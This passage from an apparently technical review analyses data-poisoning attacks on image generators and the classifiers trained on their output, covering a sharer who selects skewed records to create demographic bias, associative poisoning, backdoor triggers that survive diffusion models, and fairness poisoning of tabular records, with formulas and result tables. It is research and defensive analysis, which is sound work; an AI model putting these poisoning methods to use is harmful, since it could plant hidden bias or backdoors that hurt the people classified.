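The sharer is the attacker and cannot see the images the receiver generates, the receiver's own data, the classifier or its training procedure. Earlier attacks on fairness typically needed such knowledge, because the attacker chose poisoned samples by their effect on the model. Here the sharer knows only that the receiver will train on generated images, and can only choose which of its own records to train the generator on.

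The sharer therefore selects records in which group and label go together more often than they do in the full collection. Luo and colleagues express this goal with mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. From the full collection D, the sharer picks a subset D_p that solves

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq D} I(S_p;Y_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left| I(X_p,S_p;Y_p) - I(X,S;Y) \right| \le \xi$$

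X is the image, S is the group, Y is the label, and the subscript p marks the selected records. The first expression ties group to label. To protect the receiver's accuracy, the condition keeps the selected images about as informative about their labels as the full collection, within a tolerance ξ that the experiments set at 10% of the original value.

A fraction α of the generator's training set comes from this selection, and the rest is a random draw from the clean records. Suppose that half the people in the clean records are women and that half of each sex smile. If α = 0.5 and the selected records contain only smiling women and unsmiling men, in equal numbers, then 75% of the women and 25% of the men in the generator's training set smile. The label gap is then 0.5, and in this idealised case it always equals α. The mutual information between sex and smiling rises from 0 to 0.19 bits,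 where 1 bit would mean that each determines the other. The overall proportions of women and of smiling people stay the same, as in associative poisoning.

### Why the attack aims only at demographic parity

A demographic parity gap of zero means zero mutual information between prediction and group. The sharer cannot observe the predictions, but a trained classifier generally reproduces the labels it learned from, so the labels can stand in for them. This substitution does not work for equalized odds, because an attacker would need to know the true labels, the groups and the classifier's predictions together to widen the equalized odds gap. Luo and colleagues leave attacks on equalized odds to future work on sharers who take part in training the receiver's classifier.

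This limits what the sharer can target, but the harm may be wider. In this experiment's test set, positive labels are equally common in both groups, so the demographic parity gap is the average of the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. The equalized odds gap is the larger of these two differences in absolute size, so it is at least as large as the demographic parity gap. Each fairness loss below is therefore also a lower bound on the poisoned classifier's equalized odds gap.

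### The experiment

The images came from CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Luo and colleagues set up two tasks, predicting whether a face is "attractive" and whether it is smiling, and used sex as the group in both. They discarded photographs until the four combinations of sex and label were equally common, then gave 80% of the remainder to the sharer and used the other 20% as the receiver's test set. All images were 32 by 32 pixels.

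The experiments used six generators: three diffusion models (DDPM, NCSN and SDEM), two GANs (SNGAN and SSGAN) and one VAE (RHVAE). Each was trained on 6,000 images, and training sets of 4,000 to 10,000 images gave consistent results. The receiver's classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Unless the paper states otherwise, results are averages over ten attacks with different random seeds.

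For comparison, they attacked the generator by flipping the labels of a fraction α of its training images. To strengthen the attack, they used mutual information to choose which labels to flip instead of choosing at random.

Luo and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.5 with the DDPM generator and synthetic-only training. The selection attack's accuracy loss generally stayed below 5%, while its fairness loss grew with α. Label flipping usually caused more unfairness but reduced accuracy much more. In some cases at α = 0.1, it caused less unfairness than the selection attack. They attribute this to a known side effect of a few wrong labels, which can act as regularisation (reducing overfitting) and make a classifier more accurate. They drew the same conclusions from Adult, a dataset of personal records used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 a year.

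### Results by generator

The table gives the results for synthetic-only training at α = 0.5, with the label-flipping figures in brackets.

| Generator | "Attractive": accuracy loss | "Attractive": fairness loss | "Smiling": accuracy loss | "Smiling": fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 2.61% (19.04%) | 0.2955 (0.4177) | 3.74% (19.35%) | 0.3325 (0.4542) |
| NCSN (diffusion) | 1.65% (19.04%) | 0.2781 (0.3734) | 3.21% (29.20%) | 0.3124 (0.4208) |
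| SDEM (diffusion) | 2.82% (17.76%) | 0.2664 (0.3633) | 2.66% (27.61%) | 0.2888 (0.3784) |
| SNGAN (GAN) | 7.15% (16.85%) | 0.2532 (0.3496) | 4.28% (28.24%) | 0.2365 (0.2626) |
| SSGAN (GAN) | 6.49% (14.49%) | 0.1453 (0.3372) | 5.49% (23.12%) | 0.1715 (0.3687) |
| RHVAE (VAE) | 6.59% (17.08%) | 0.2511 (0.3299) | 7.56% (20.85%) | 0.2191 (0.3560) |

For DDPM on "attractive", label flipping caused 1.4 times the fairness loss of the selection attack and about seven times the accuracy loss. A classifier with 80% accuracy would drop to about 65% under label flipping, which a receiver with a clean test set would notice. Under the selection attack it would drop to about 78%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

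Luo and colleagues report accuracy losses rather than accuracies, but the limit derived earlier (with equal groups and equal label rates, the gap is at most twice the error rate) bounds the accuracy. A gap of at least 0.2955 requires the poisoned DDPM classifier to be wrong on at least 14.8% of faces. Since the accuracy loss was only 2.61%, the classifier trained on unpoisoned images must already have been wrong on at least 12.5%. Most of the errors therefore existed before the attack, and the poison mainly changed which group they affected and in which direction.

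The attack therefore depends on the task being hard for the classifier. If the unpoisoned classifier had been 95% accurate, the same accuracy loss would have left it at 92.5% and limited the gap to 0.15, about half the measured gap. To get a larger gap, the sharer would have had to accept a larger and more visible fall in accuracy.

### How correct labels make a classifier unfair

All the labels in the selection attack are correct, so the classifier can still learn what a smile looks like. When it is unsure whether a face is smiling, the skewed data lead it to predict a smile for women and no smile for men.

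A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. It assumes that the visual evidence for a smile follows two bell curves of equal width, one for smiling faces and one for the others, which overlap enough to limit accuracy to 80%. It also assumes that the classifier can see each person's sex and makes the best possible use of a label gap of 0.5. On a balanced test set, its predictions then have a demographic parity gap of 0.36, and its accuracy loss is 5.8%. The losses measured with the diffusion models were somewhat smaller, at 0.27 to 0.33 for fairness and 1.7% to 3.7% for accuracy. This could be because the generator lost a little of the skew or because the classifier did not use sex as fully as it could.

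In this model, halving the label gap reduces the prediction gap from 0.36 to 0.17 and the accuracy loss from 5.8% to 1.3%. As the skew weakens, the accuracy loss shrinks much faster than the unfairness.

### Why better generators pass on more bias

The diffusion models were the better generators by the usual standards, but they also transmitted the most bias. The average fairness loss for the three diffusion models was 0.280 on "attractive" and 0.311 on "smiling", compared with 0.217 and 0.209 for the other three models. Luo and colleagues attribute this to distribution coverage, since a GAN that omits some kinds of image, or a VAE that blurs fine detail, passes on less of the bias.

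Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers trained each generator on CelebA data in which men made up half of the smiling faces, then estimated that proportion from 200 generated images. The estimates were off by 0.004 to 0.056 for the diffusion models, by 0.09 and 0.11 for the GANs and by 0.20 for the VAE. The diffusion models did not need full training to achieve this coverage. When training stopped after 800 of the usual 1,500 passes through the data, their errors were still below 0.05. The receiver could use the same kind of count to audit a generator.

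Coverage separates the diffusion models from the other generators, but it does not predict the order within either group. The VAE distorted the proportion of men most, yet it transmitted about as much bias as SNGAN. SSGAN had the smallest coverage error of the three and transmitted the least bias. Among the diffusion models, DDPM had the largest coverage error and the largest fairness loss. Coverage may fail to predict the order because the test counts a single feature, whereas the attack depends on how two features occur together. With 200 images, the measured proportion also has a standard error of about 0.035 from chance alone.

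The paper's explanation for the accuracy losses is less convincing. It suggests that GAN and VAE images look worse, which makes the synthetic data less like the real test set. But the baseline classifier also learns from generated images, so if they come from the same generator, the harm from poor quality should largely cancel out. Poor images could still matter if they make the classifier less certain and so more dependent on the skewed proportions, but the experiment does not test that. The paper also reports that label flipping reduced accuracy more with diffusion models than with GANs. This is true for "attractive", but on "smiling" DDPM had the smallest accuracy loss of all six generators.

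In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured coverage on faces without poisoning the data. They trained generators on CelebA and compared how common each label was in the original and generated images. Their large diffusion model shifted the frequency of clear-cut attributes such as "male" by as little as 0.7 percentage points on average. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as "attractive" and "smiling", the smallest average shift was 3.3 points. BigGAN, a widely used GAN, shifted them considerably more, although its images scored about as well on quality. A smaller diffusion model also shifted them considerably more, which suggests that model size matters as well as type.

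*Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) reports the opposite result. Perera and Patel trained a diffusion model and a GAN on balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 faces, a range that includes the 6,000 used by Luo and colleagues. Above 1,000 images, the GAN's output kept roughly equal numbers of men and women, while the diffusion model's output departed further from balance. A diffusion model trained on a larger set of faces, 57% of them White, produced 66% White faces.

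The conflict may come from differences in the generators' quality rather than their type. With 5,000 training faces balanced by sex, Perera and Patel's diffusion model had an FID of about 65 and their GAN about 26. FID measures the distance between real and generated images, so lower is better. On those datasets, the GAN also kept the proportions of its training data better. A receiver who chose a generator by image quality would often choose the one that passes on more of the sharer's skew.

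How images are sampled from a trained generator also affects their bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) varied only the sampling settings of diffusion models that had learned a strong link between two attributes. The link came out weaker than in the training data with few denoising steps, and stronger with more steps or with stronger guidance towards the requested class. The differences between DDPM, NCSN and SDEM in the table are small enough that sampling settings might account for them. A receiver who changed those settings could also get more or less bias from the same poisoned model.

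Generators may also fail to cover rare groups, which the balanced data of Luo and colleagues did not contain. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, inserted artificial marks into a few medical training images. The diffusion models either dropped the mark or reproduced the whole image that contained it, and did not place the mark in new images. If the skewed records in a hospital's collection concern only a few patients from a small minority, the generator may pass on less of the skew than the experiments on balanced data suggest. It may also produce too few usable images of that minority, which would be a different kind of unfairness.

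### Results when the receiver adds real images

Luo and colleagues repeated the DDPM experiment at α = 0.5 with real images making up 10% to 50% of the receiver's training set. The next two tables, the first of which is for "attractive", compare their results with the linear dilution formula, which multiplies the synthetic-only fairness loss by 1 − ρ. The rows at 0% repeat the earlier figures.

| Real share ρ | Accuracy loss | Fairness loss | Linear dilution predicts | Label flipping: accuracy loss | Label flipping: fairness loss |
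|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.61% | 0.2955 | 0.2955 | 19.04% | 0.4177 |
| 10% | 3.25% | 0.2639 | 0.266 | 13.26% | 0.4431 |
| 20% | 3.31% | 0.2301 | 0.236 | 10.52% | 0.3395 |
| 30% | 2.99% | 0.1657 | 0.207 | 10.37% | 0.3004 |
| 40% | 2.70% | 0.1261 | 0.177 | 7.01% | 0.2183 |
| 50% | 1.56% | 0.1031 | 0.148 | 6.77% | 0.2038 |

The second is for "smiling".

| Real share ρ | Accuracy loss | Fairness loss | Linear dilution predicts | Label flipping: accuracy loss | Label flipping: fairness loss |
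|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.74% | 0.3325 | 0.3325 | 19.35% | 0.4542 |
| 10% | 4.07% | 0.2682 | 0.299 | 19.55% | 0.4346 |
| 20% | 3.58% | 0.2017 | 0.266 | 16.56% | 0.3605 |
| 30% | 1.43% | 0.1590 | 0.233 | 12.97% | 0.3265 |
| 40% | 0.33% | 0.1223 | 0.200 | 9.58% | 0.2478 |
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.0988 | 0.166 | 7.89% | 0.1430 |

Adding real images weakened the attack more than linear dilution predicts, but did not remove it. With equal numbers of real and generated images, 35% of the original fairness loss remained on "attractive" and 30% on "smiling", compared with the 50% that linear dilution predicts.

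The results at small real shares matter most for a receiver with scarce data. A clinic that has 400 real photographs and generates 3,600 more has a real share of 10%. At that share, 89% of the fairness loss remained on "attractive" and 81% on "smiling". To reach a real share of 50%, the clinic could add only 400 generated images.

Accuracy becomes a less reliable warning sign of poisoning as the share of real images rises. On "smiling", a receiver whose training data were half real would see an accuracy loss of 0.08%, which no ordinary test would detect, and a fairness gap about 0.10 wider than without the poison. This matches the simple model above, which predicts that accuracy recovers before fairness. The results on "attractive" fit the model badly, because the accuracy loss was higher with 10% and 20% real images than with none, and was still 1.56% at 50%.

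### Possible reasons for the fast decline

The model of doubtful faces explains only a small part of the difference. When half the images are real, it predicts that 47% of the original gap remains, compared with 50% under linear dilution and 30% to 35% in the experiment.

A second possible reason is that a real image counts for more than a generated one, because the receiver tests on real photographs and real training images match them more closely. *AIM-Fair* (2025), which uses generated images to repair biased classifiers, attributes the lower accuracy of models trained only on synthetic data partly to such a "domain gap". The "smiling" results fit this idea well, since the formula reproduces all five fairness losses to within 0.007 if each real image counts as 2.45 generated ones. Reducing the fairness loss to 0.05 would then require a real share of about 70%, compared with 85% under linear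 dilution, though no one has tested shares that high. On "attractive", the implied weight is only about 1.1 at real shares of 10% and 20%, and rises to between 1.8 and 2.0 at higher shares.

The label-flipping results count against this explanation, at least as a general rule. If real images counted double, they should also have diluted the flipped labels faster than linearly, but with 20% to 50% real images, the fairness loss from label flipping was within about 0.03 of the linear prediction in every case but one. The exception was "smiling" at half real, where the loss was 0.143 and linear dilution predicts 0.227.

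Real images may instead make the classifier more accurate, leaving fewer ambiguous faces whose classification depends on the skew. This explanation fits both attacks better. In the simple model, if adding real images raised attainable accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gap with half the images real would be 0.115, or 32% of the original 0.36, which is close to the experimental result. Label flipping would interfere with this recovery because the remaining false labels keep the classifier inaccurate. The accuracies would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper gives only relative losses.

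Some of the pattern may be noise. Label flipping on "attractive" caused more unfairness with 10% real images than with none, which dilution would not explain. Luo and colleagues report averages without the spread between runs, so differences of two or three hundredths between neighbouring rows deserve little weight. The overall departure from linear dilution is larger than that and appears for both labels.

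### How far the results apply

The real images in this experiment probably helped more than a clinic's own would. The starting data were balanced by sex and label, whereas a clinic's few hundred photographs may already contain a gap between groups or include very few members of one group. As shown earlier, the effective real share can then be much lower in the minority group than in the set as a whole. The paper varies only the proportion of real images and does not give their number or the size of the mixed set. A set that is 50% real could contain 3,000 real photographs or 300, and the smaller set would probably allow a larger gap.

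The small images and small classifier probably favour the attacker. Many expressions are hard to read at 32 by 32 pixels, and a small network trained from scratch makes errors that a larger pretrained one would avoid. Fewer errors would limit the gap that the attacker could create without a visible loss of accuracy. But a larger network might also recognise a person's sex more reliably and so learn the skew more fully. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

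The two tasks are also unusually ambiguous. The "attractive" label depends on the opinion of whoever labelled the photographs, and Zhang and colleagues caution that such labels reflect particular cultural norms. They found many borderline faces for both "attractive" and "smiling". A skew in the training data has the most influence on these faces. Some medical judgements, such as whether to refer a borderline skin lesion, are similarly uncertain, but others are much clearer.

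A value of α = 0.5 is realistic for a dishonest hospital, which can choose all of its generator's training data, but far too high for an outsider who slips records into someone else's collection. In the simple model, α = 0.1 would give a gap of about 0.07 with synthetic-only training. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of synthetic images, it would be about 0.03 when half the images are real, which is too small for most clinics to measure.

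Little later work helps settle these questions. Luo and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and last revised it that September, and no replication or direct extension from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, lists it as the only attack in its table of fairness risks. The attack's main weakness, according to the survey, is its limited reach beyond diffusion models, although on "attractive" two of the three other generators still transmitted most of the bias. Chan and Tong's newer fairness attack adds samples directly to the classifier's training data, and they leave other types of data to future work.

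The experiment also combines real and generated images in only one way, by pooling them. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares pooling with training in two stages, first on generated images and then on a small real set. Over five paired runs, the Matthews correlation coefficient (a measure of accuracy on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.696 for the pooled classifier and 0.805 for the two-stage classifier. Clinics thus have good reason to prefer training in two stages.

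It is less clear whether training in two stages would protect data-poor users against a poisoned generator. In the version that performed better, the generated images were balanced across demographic groups, and the short second stage preserved the benefit of that balance. When the generated images instead copied the proportions of biased real data, the classifier inherited the bias and did worse at every size of the real set. If a dishonest sharer skewed the first-stage images, that skew might also survive the second stage, in which case the remaining harm would be greater than one would expect from the share of real images.

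## Experiments on whether a generator copies or magnifies poison in its own training images

An honest hospital, unlike the one in the sharer's attack, may train its generator on a collection that an outsider has altered. The poison must then pass through the generator to reach the clinic, and the generator may copy it in proportion, magnify it or lose it.

Seven studies from 2023 to 2026 bear on whether a generator copies or magnifies poison in its training images. Five concern backdoors, and four of those report a backdoor success rate, the fraction of trigger-carrying test images that a classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class (the target class). None of the seven reports a demographic parity gap or an equalized odds gap. Only the work on associative poisoning involves a demographic feature, and it evaluates the generator's output alone.

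### Changing which features occur together

In the associative poisoning of Mohus and colleagues, the attacker replaces real records with other real records and does not edit any images. The table adds the diagnosis rate in each group to the earlier example, in which half the patients are women and half have a diagnosis.

| Share of all records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.35 |
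| Women without it | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Men with the diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Men without it | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| All women | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All patients with the diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis rate among women | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis rate among men | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The attacker replaces 20% of the records to create this label gap of 0.40. The sharer's selection attack needs a poisoned share of 0.40 for the same gap, because half of the records it selects would have fitted the skew anyway. In general, if a group makes up a fraction u of the data and the attacker adds ε to each of the two favoured cells, the label gap changes by

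$$\frac{\varepsilon}{u(1-u)}$$

at the cost of replacing a fraction 2ε of the records. For a group that makes up 10% of the collection, replacing 4% of the records opens a gap of 0.22.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA faces with a GAN and a diffusion model. They used only the GAN on Recipe1M, a collection of food photographs labelled with ingredients, because the diffusion model did not train stably on it. For each setting, they trained ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data, and labelled the generated images with automatic classifiers. The table gives the average correlation between the two features in these images.

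| Features | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

The correlation moved in the intended direction in all six cases, and each change was statistically significant. The diffusion model passed on less of the poison than the GAN, the reverse of their order in the sharer's attack.

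Both generators weakened the poison, but it is hard to say by how much because the dose is unclear. In the paper's worked example for cheekbones and sex, the attacker replaces 70,170 of 121,599 training images (58%), which would raise the correlation in the training data from −0.25 to about 0.94. But the replacements came from a held-out fifth of CelebA, about 40,000 images, which could not supply that many without repeats. The comparison is safer for generators trained on clean images, which weakened the natural correlation from −0.25 to −0.135 (GAN) and −0.063 (diffusion), so ordinary associations are affected too. Some of the weakening is probably measurement error, since the classifiers that labelled the generated images made mistakes.

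The attack is meant to leave the frequency of each feature unchanged, and Mohus and colleagues found no significant change in any of the six cases. However, the test is weak because the GANs varied so much. Across the twenty trained for the cheekbones experiment, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, compared with 45% in the training data, so a shift of a few percentage points would go undetected.

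Image quality was not a reliable sign of poisoning either. Poisoning significantly worsened the GAN's FID for both pairs of facial features, significantly improved it for vanilla and baking soda, and made no significant difference for olive oil and eggs. The diffusion model's FID did not change significantly. A clinic would have no unpoisoned version of the generator for comparison, so it could make little use of such differences.

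In a test on the GAN with the mouth and lipstick features, the correlation rose roughly in line with the share of the data the attacker controlled, which ranged from 5% to 30%. It differed significantly from the clean level at shares of 10% and above. The attack mostly failed when it targeted average colours instead of yes-or-no features. Only one of six attempts on the GAN changed the correlation significantly, and an attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue in the diffusion model weakened it slightly.

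Nobody trained a classifier on this output, but the simple model of doubtful faces used for the sharer's attack gives a rough idea of the harm. It can be applied here because the correlation between two equally common features equals the label gap. With synthetic-only training, the GAN's label gap of 0.44 would lead to a demographic parity gap of about 0.31, and the diffusion model's label gap of 0.16 would lead to one of about 0.11. If half the training images were real and balanced, the demographic parity gaps would be about 0.15 and 0.05.

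### Copying in proportion

The clearest case of one-for-one copying comes from handwritten digits. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, started with a classifier that read clean test digits with 99% accuracy. They made small changes to the 60,000 training images that left the digits legible to people but caused the classifier to misread 86.5% of them. The changed images kept their correct labels. The classifier misread 93.6% of the new digits from a diffusion model trained only on the misread images, compared with 0.5% of those from a model trained on clean digits.

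They then trained six generators on sets in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images were altered. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share of altered training images. It also made similar mistakes on the altered and generated images. For example, if it tended to mistake altered threes for eights, it tended to do the same with generated threes. The correlation between the two patterns of confusion was between 0.79 and 0.98 for each digit.

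These shares are much larger than most outsiders could control, and the experiment does not show whether copying stays proportional at 1%. An image counts as "affected" here only if it fools a classifier trained on clean data. Beerens and colleagues did not train a classifier on the altered output, whose labels look correct to a person.

### Marks that appear more often than in the training data

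Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, found far more poison in the output than its share of the training set would suggest. Their attacker puts a small mark on images from other classes and relabels them as the target class, so a marked photograph of a church, for example, gets the caption for a garbage truck. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, on poisoned versions of ImageNette (ten classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes), using its ordinary training procedure. With a nominal poisoned share of 10%, 73.4% of the 1,000 target-class images generated by the model fine-tuned on ImageNette carried the mark.

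Comparing 73.4% with 10% exaggerates the effect, because all the poisoned images share one caption. Marking 10% of the images in each of nine other classes and moving them to the target class adds 0.9 of a class, so marked images make up 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the images captioned "garbage truck". Pan and colleagues use this class-level share as the baseline in their charts. The next table uses the same calculation and assumes classes of equal size.

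| Dataset | Poisoned share | Marked images under the target caption, in training | Marked images in output for that caption | Marked output showing the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 50% | 34% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 73% | 54% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90% | 53% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94% | 70% |

On this basis the magnification is still substantial, at 1.5 to 2.2 times. Most of the increase comes from correct pictures of the target object with the mark on them, which the training data did not contain. The generator apparently learned to associate the caption with both garbage trucks and the mark, and then combined the two. When Pan and colleagues relabelled images without marking them, the output contained wrong objects but no marks. At a poisoned share of 1%, most marked outputs showed the right object, but at 10% most showed the wrong one.

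The magnification largely disappears if a user generates equal numbers of images per class. In the poisoned ImageNette data, the target class was more than twice as large as each of the others, and balanced generation reduces it to a tenth of the set. Marked images made up 9% of the training set and would make up about 7% of the balanced output, if the other captions produce no marks. Images with a wrong label would fall from 9% to about 5%.

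This helps explain why the backdoor often failed to reach the next model. Pan and colleagues trained one classifier on the poisoned originals and another on the same number of generated images, and the table gives the backdoor success rate for each.

| Mark | Poisoned share | ImageNette: originals | ImageNette: generated | Caltech15: originals | Caltech15: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 1% | 87% | 0.7% | 96% | 1.3% |
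| Small square | 5% | 99% | 56% | 100% | 9.6% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 1% | 65% | 1.4% | 83% | 48% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 5% | 96% | 10% | 96% | 65% |
| Slight warping | 1% | 96% | 1.7% | 90% | 30% |
| Slight warping | 5% | 100% | 3.4% | 100% | 52% |

Caltech15 is the closer match to data-scarce training, with 200 images per class and 28 poisoned images in total at a 1% poisoning rate. There, the generator often passed on a usable backdoor. The generated images also lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points on ImageNette and 9 to 13 on Caltech15, so a clinic would give up a good deal of accuracy for the generator's accidental protection.

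### Backdoors that survive the generator

In other experiments, the generator passed the backdoor on almost intact. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) put a trigger on images of the target class only and left every label correct. They trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained a classifier on equal numbers of clean real images and generated ones. They compared it with a classifier trained only on real data, with the same share of triggered images planted directly. Success rates depended on the type of trigger and on whether all or half of the target class carried it.

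| Pattern | All marked: planted directly | All marked: through the generator | Half marked: planted directly | Half marked: through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular stripes | 97% | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Simple mark on images made hard to classify | 67% | 72% | 36% | 14% |
| Fine pattern (Narcissus) | 99% | 63% | 98% | 59% |
| Fine pattern (COMBAT) | 98% | 75% | 93% | 64% |

Accuracy did not reveal the backdoors, because the extra images raised it. The backdoored classifiers scored between 94.2% and 94.6%, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained on real images alone.

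The backdoor also worked when real data were scarcer. The attack succeeded 60% of the time with the stripes and 65% with a smoothed version of the COMBAT pattern against a simple classifier built on a pretrained image model and trained only on synthetic images. In another test, with five real and 800 generated images per class (0.6% real), the generated images raised clean accuracy by more than 10%, and the backdoor still worked.

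Poisoning a generator would be harder for an outsider than these results suggest. Marking the whole target class means altering 10% of CIFAR-10. Most users also fine-tune an existing generator, since training one from scratch is expensive. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the COMBAT pattern in the ordinary way, the attack's success rate was 2.5%. It reached 46.5% only after they changed both the pattern and the training objective, and someone who only contributes data cannot change the objective.

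Fine patterns also do badly on generated images when the attacker adds them directly. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, worked with small datasets, three of them with 100 real images per class, and generated four images for each real one. The attacker marked a fifth of the target class's training images. Averaged over six datasets, the COMBAT pattern succeeded 23% of the time on the original images and 8% on the enlarged sets, while the Narcissus pattern succeeded 25% and 18% of the time. The researchers attribute the drop to generated images being easier to recognise despite the pattern, so the classifier relies on it less. A pattern worked into the generation process succeeded 72% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy. Twenty people who tried to pick the marked image out of five failed 80.2% of the time,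 compared with 80% expected from guessing.

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, give some idea of how many marked images a classifier needs, although their attacker trains and distributes the generator and so resembles the dishonest hospital. With ordinary sampling, the generator added a coloured square to between 2.7% and 28.5% of the images of one chosen class, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack, and almost never to images of other classes. They then trained classifiers on generated images alone.

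Their most striking result concerns a new set of Canadian and US traffic signs with 40 classes. In one version of the attack, 2.7% of the chosen class's images carried the square and showed the wrong sign. With 1,000 generated images per class, that is about 27 images in 40,000, and the backdoor success rate was 100%. When the marked images showed the right sign, 11.7% of the class carried the square but the success rate was only 64%. Wrong labels therefore did more damage per image, although they are also easier for a person to notice. Accuracy fell by less than one point on the traffic signs and by one to five points on CIFAR-10. (The paper's text mentions a 12% fall on CIFAR-10, which its own table does not support.)

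Another type of backdoor activates only when the user supplies the trigger. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that lets users steer a diffusion model with an image such as an outline drawing. With ten poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000, between 64% and 98% of outlines containing a small logo produced the attacker's chosen picture. More poison did not always raise this rate. For one model on faces, it was 98% with 1% of the training set poisoned, 74% with 5% and 92% with 10%. They did not train a classifier on the output. A clinic that draws outlines from its own photographs would probably never activate the backdoor, unless the logo resembled something in the photographs.

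### What makes the difference

No independent study has clearly confirmed the magnification that Pan and colleagues reported. They observed it with correctly labelled poison and with another group's attack, but no later study seems to have repeated their count on similar data. Lu and colleagues' results are evidence against magnification. If a generator magnified a mark present on half of a class, the half-marked backdoor should have been at least as strong through the generator as when planted directly. For the stripes it was weaker, at 76% through the generator against 91% directly, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the generator reproducing the mark less consistently.

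Guidance may account for some of the disagreement. It pushes each generated image towards whatever distinguishes the requested caption from images in general, which includes a mark found only under that caption. Pan and colleagues used a guidance weight of 5 and found that higher weights increased the magnification, especially at a 10% poisoned share, though the poisoned share itself had a larger effect. Lu and colleagues used a weight of 1.8 on CIFAR-10. The two groups also used different generators and marks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Lapid and Dubin found a similar dependence in their setting, where the backdoor hardly ever worked when the outline's weight was below 0.4 and, for most models, almost always worked above 0.7. Earlier evidence that stronger guidance strengthens a learned link between two attributes also fits this explanation.

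The effect of the poison depends on its share of the requested class. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a generator on 200 classes of larger photographs and marked every image in one class, about 0.5% of the total. The stripe backdoor still succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 76% when planted directly. The earlier estimate, that 250 poisoned records among 25,000 would affect about 1% of the output, assumes that they are spread over all diagnoses. If all 250 fall under a diagnosis with 1,000 records, the estimate rises to 25% of the output whenever the clinic requests that diagnosis.

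As in the sharer's attack, a generator tends to pass on less poison when it copies its training data less faithfully. Lu and colleagues give three reasons why a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion loses fine patterns: its earlier training resists new detail, it compresses images before learning from them, and its denoising steps smooth away whatever looks like noise. Copying errors can also help the attacker. When Pan and colleagues marked images that occurred more than once in the training set, marked output for the target class rose from 50% to 56% on ImageNette at a 5% share. Randomness in sampling instead reduced the number of marked images showing the wrong object.

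How much the clinic's own real images help depends on the kind of poison. In the sharer's attack, which changed only proportions, an equal mix of real and generated images removed about two thirds of the fairness loss. With the same mix in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the stripe backdoor succeeded 99.6% of the time when the whole target class was marked. As with the language-model backdoors, clean data without the trigger did not weaken the attack.

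## Experiments that insert poisoned samples directly into the training set

An attacker who can add samples directly to the clinic's training set doesn't need a generator to pass on the poison, so it arrives at full strength. But such an attacker usually controls far fewer samples than a dishonest hospital does, and someone at the clinic may look at them. The first studies of fairness poisoning used this method, mostly on tables of personal records.

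### Early attacks on fairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapted a standard accuracy attack to a new goal. They measured unfairness by disparate impact, the ratio between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

$$D = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{unprivileged})}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{privileged})}$$

The attack by Solans and colleagues adds artificial records that shift the classifier's decision boundary so that it rejects more of the unprivileged group and accepts more of the privileged one. A rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats an acceptance rate for the unprivileged group below 80% of the privileged group's as a sign of discrimination. The attack worked both when the attacker had full access to the model and its training data and when the attacker had only similar data and a substitute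 model. The tests used 2,000 artificial records and a set of more than 6,000 records for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Solans and colleagues report no large effect on overall accuracy.

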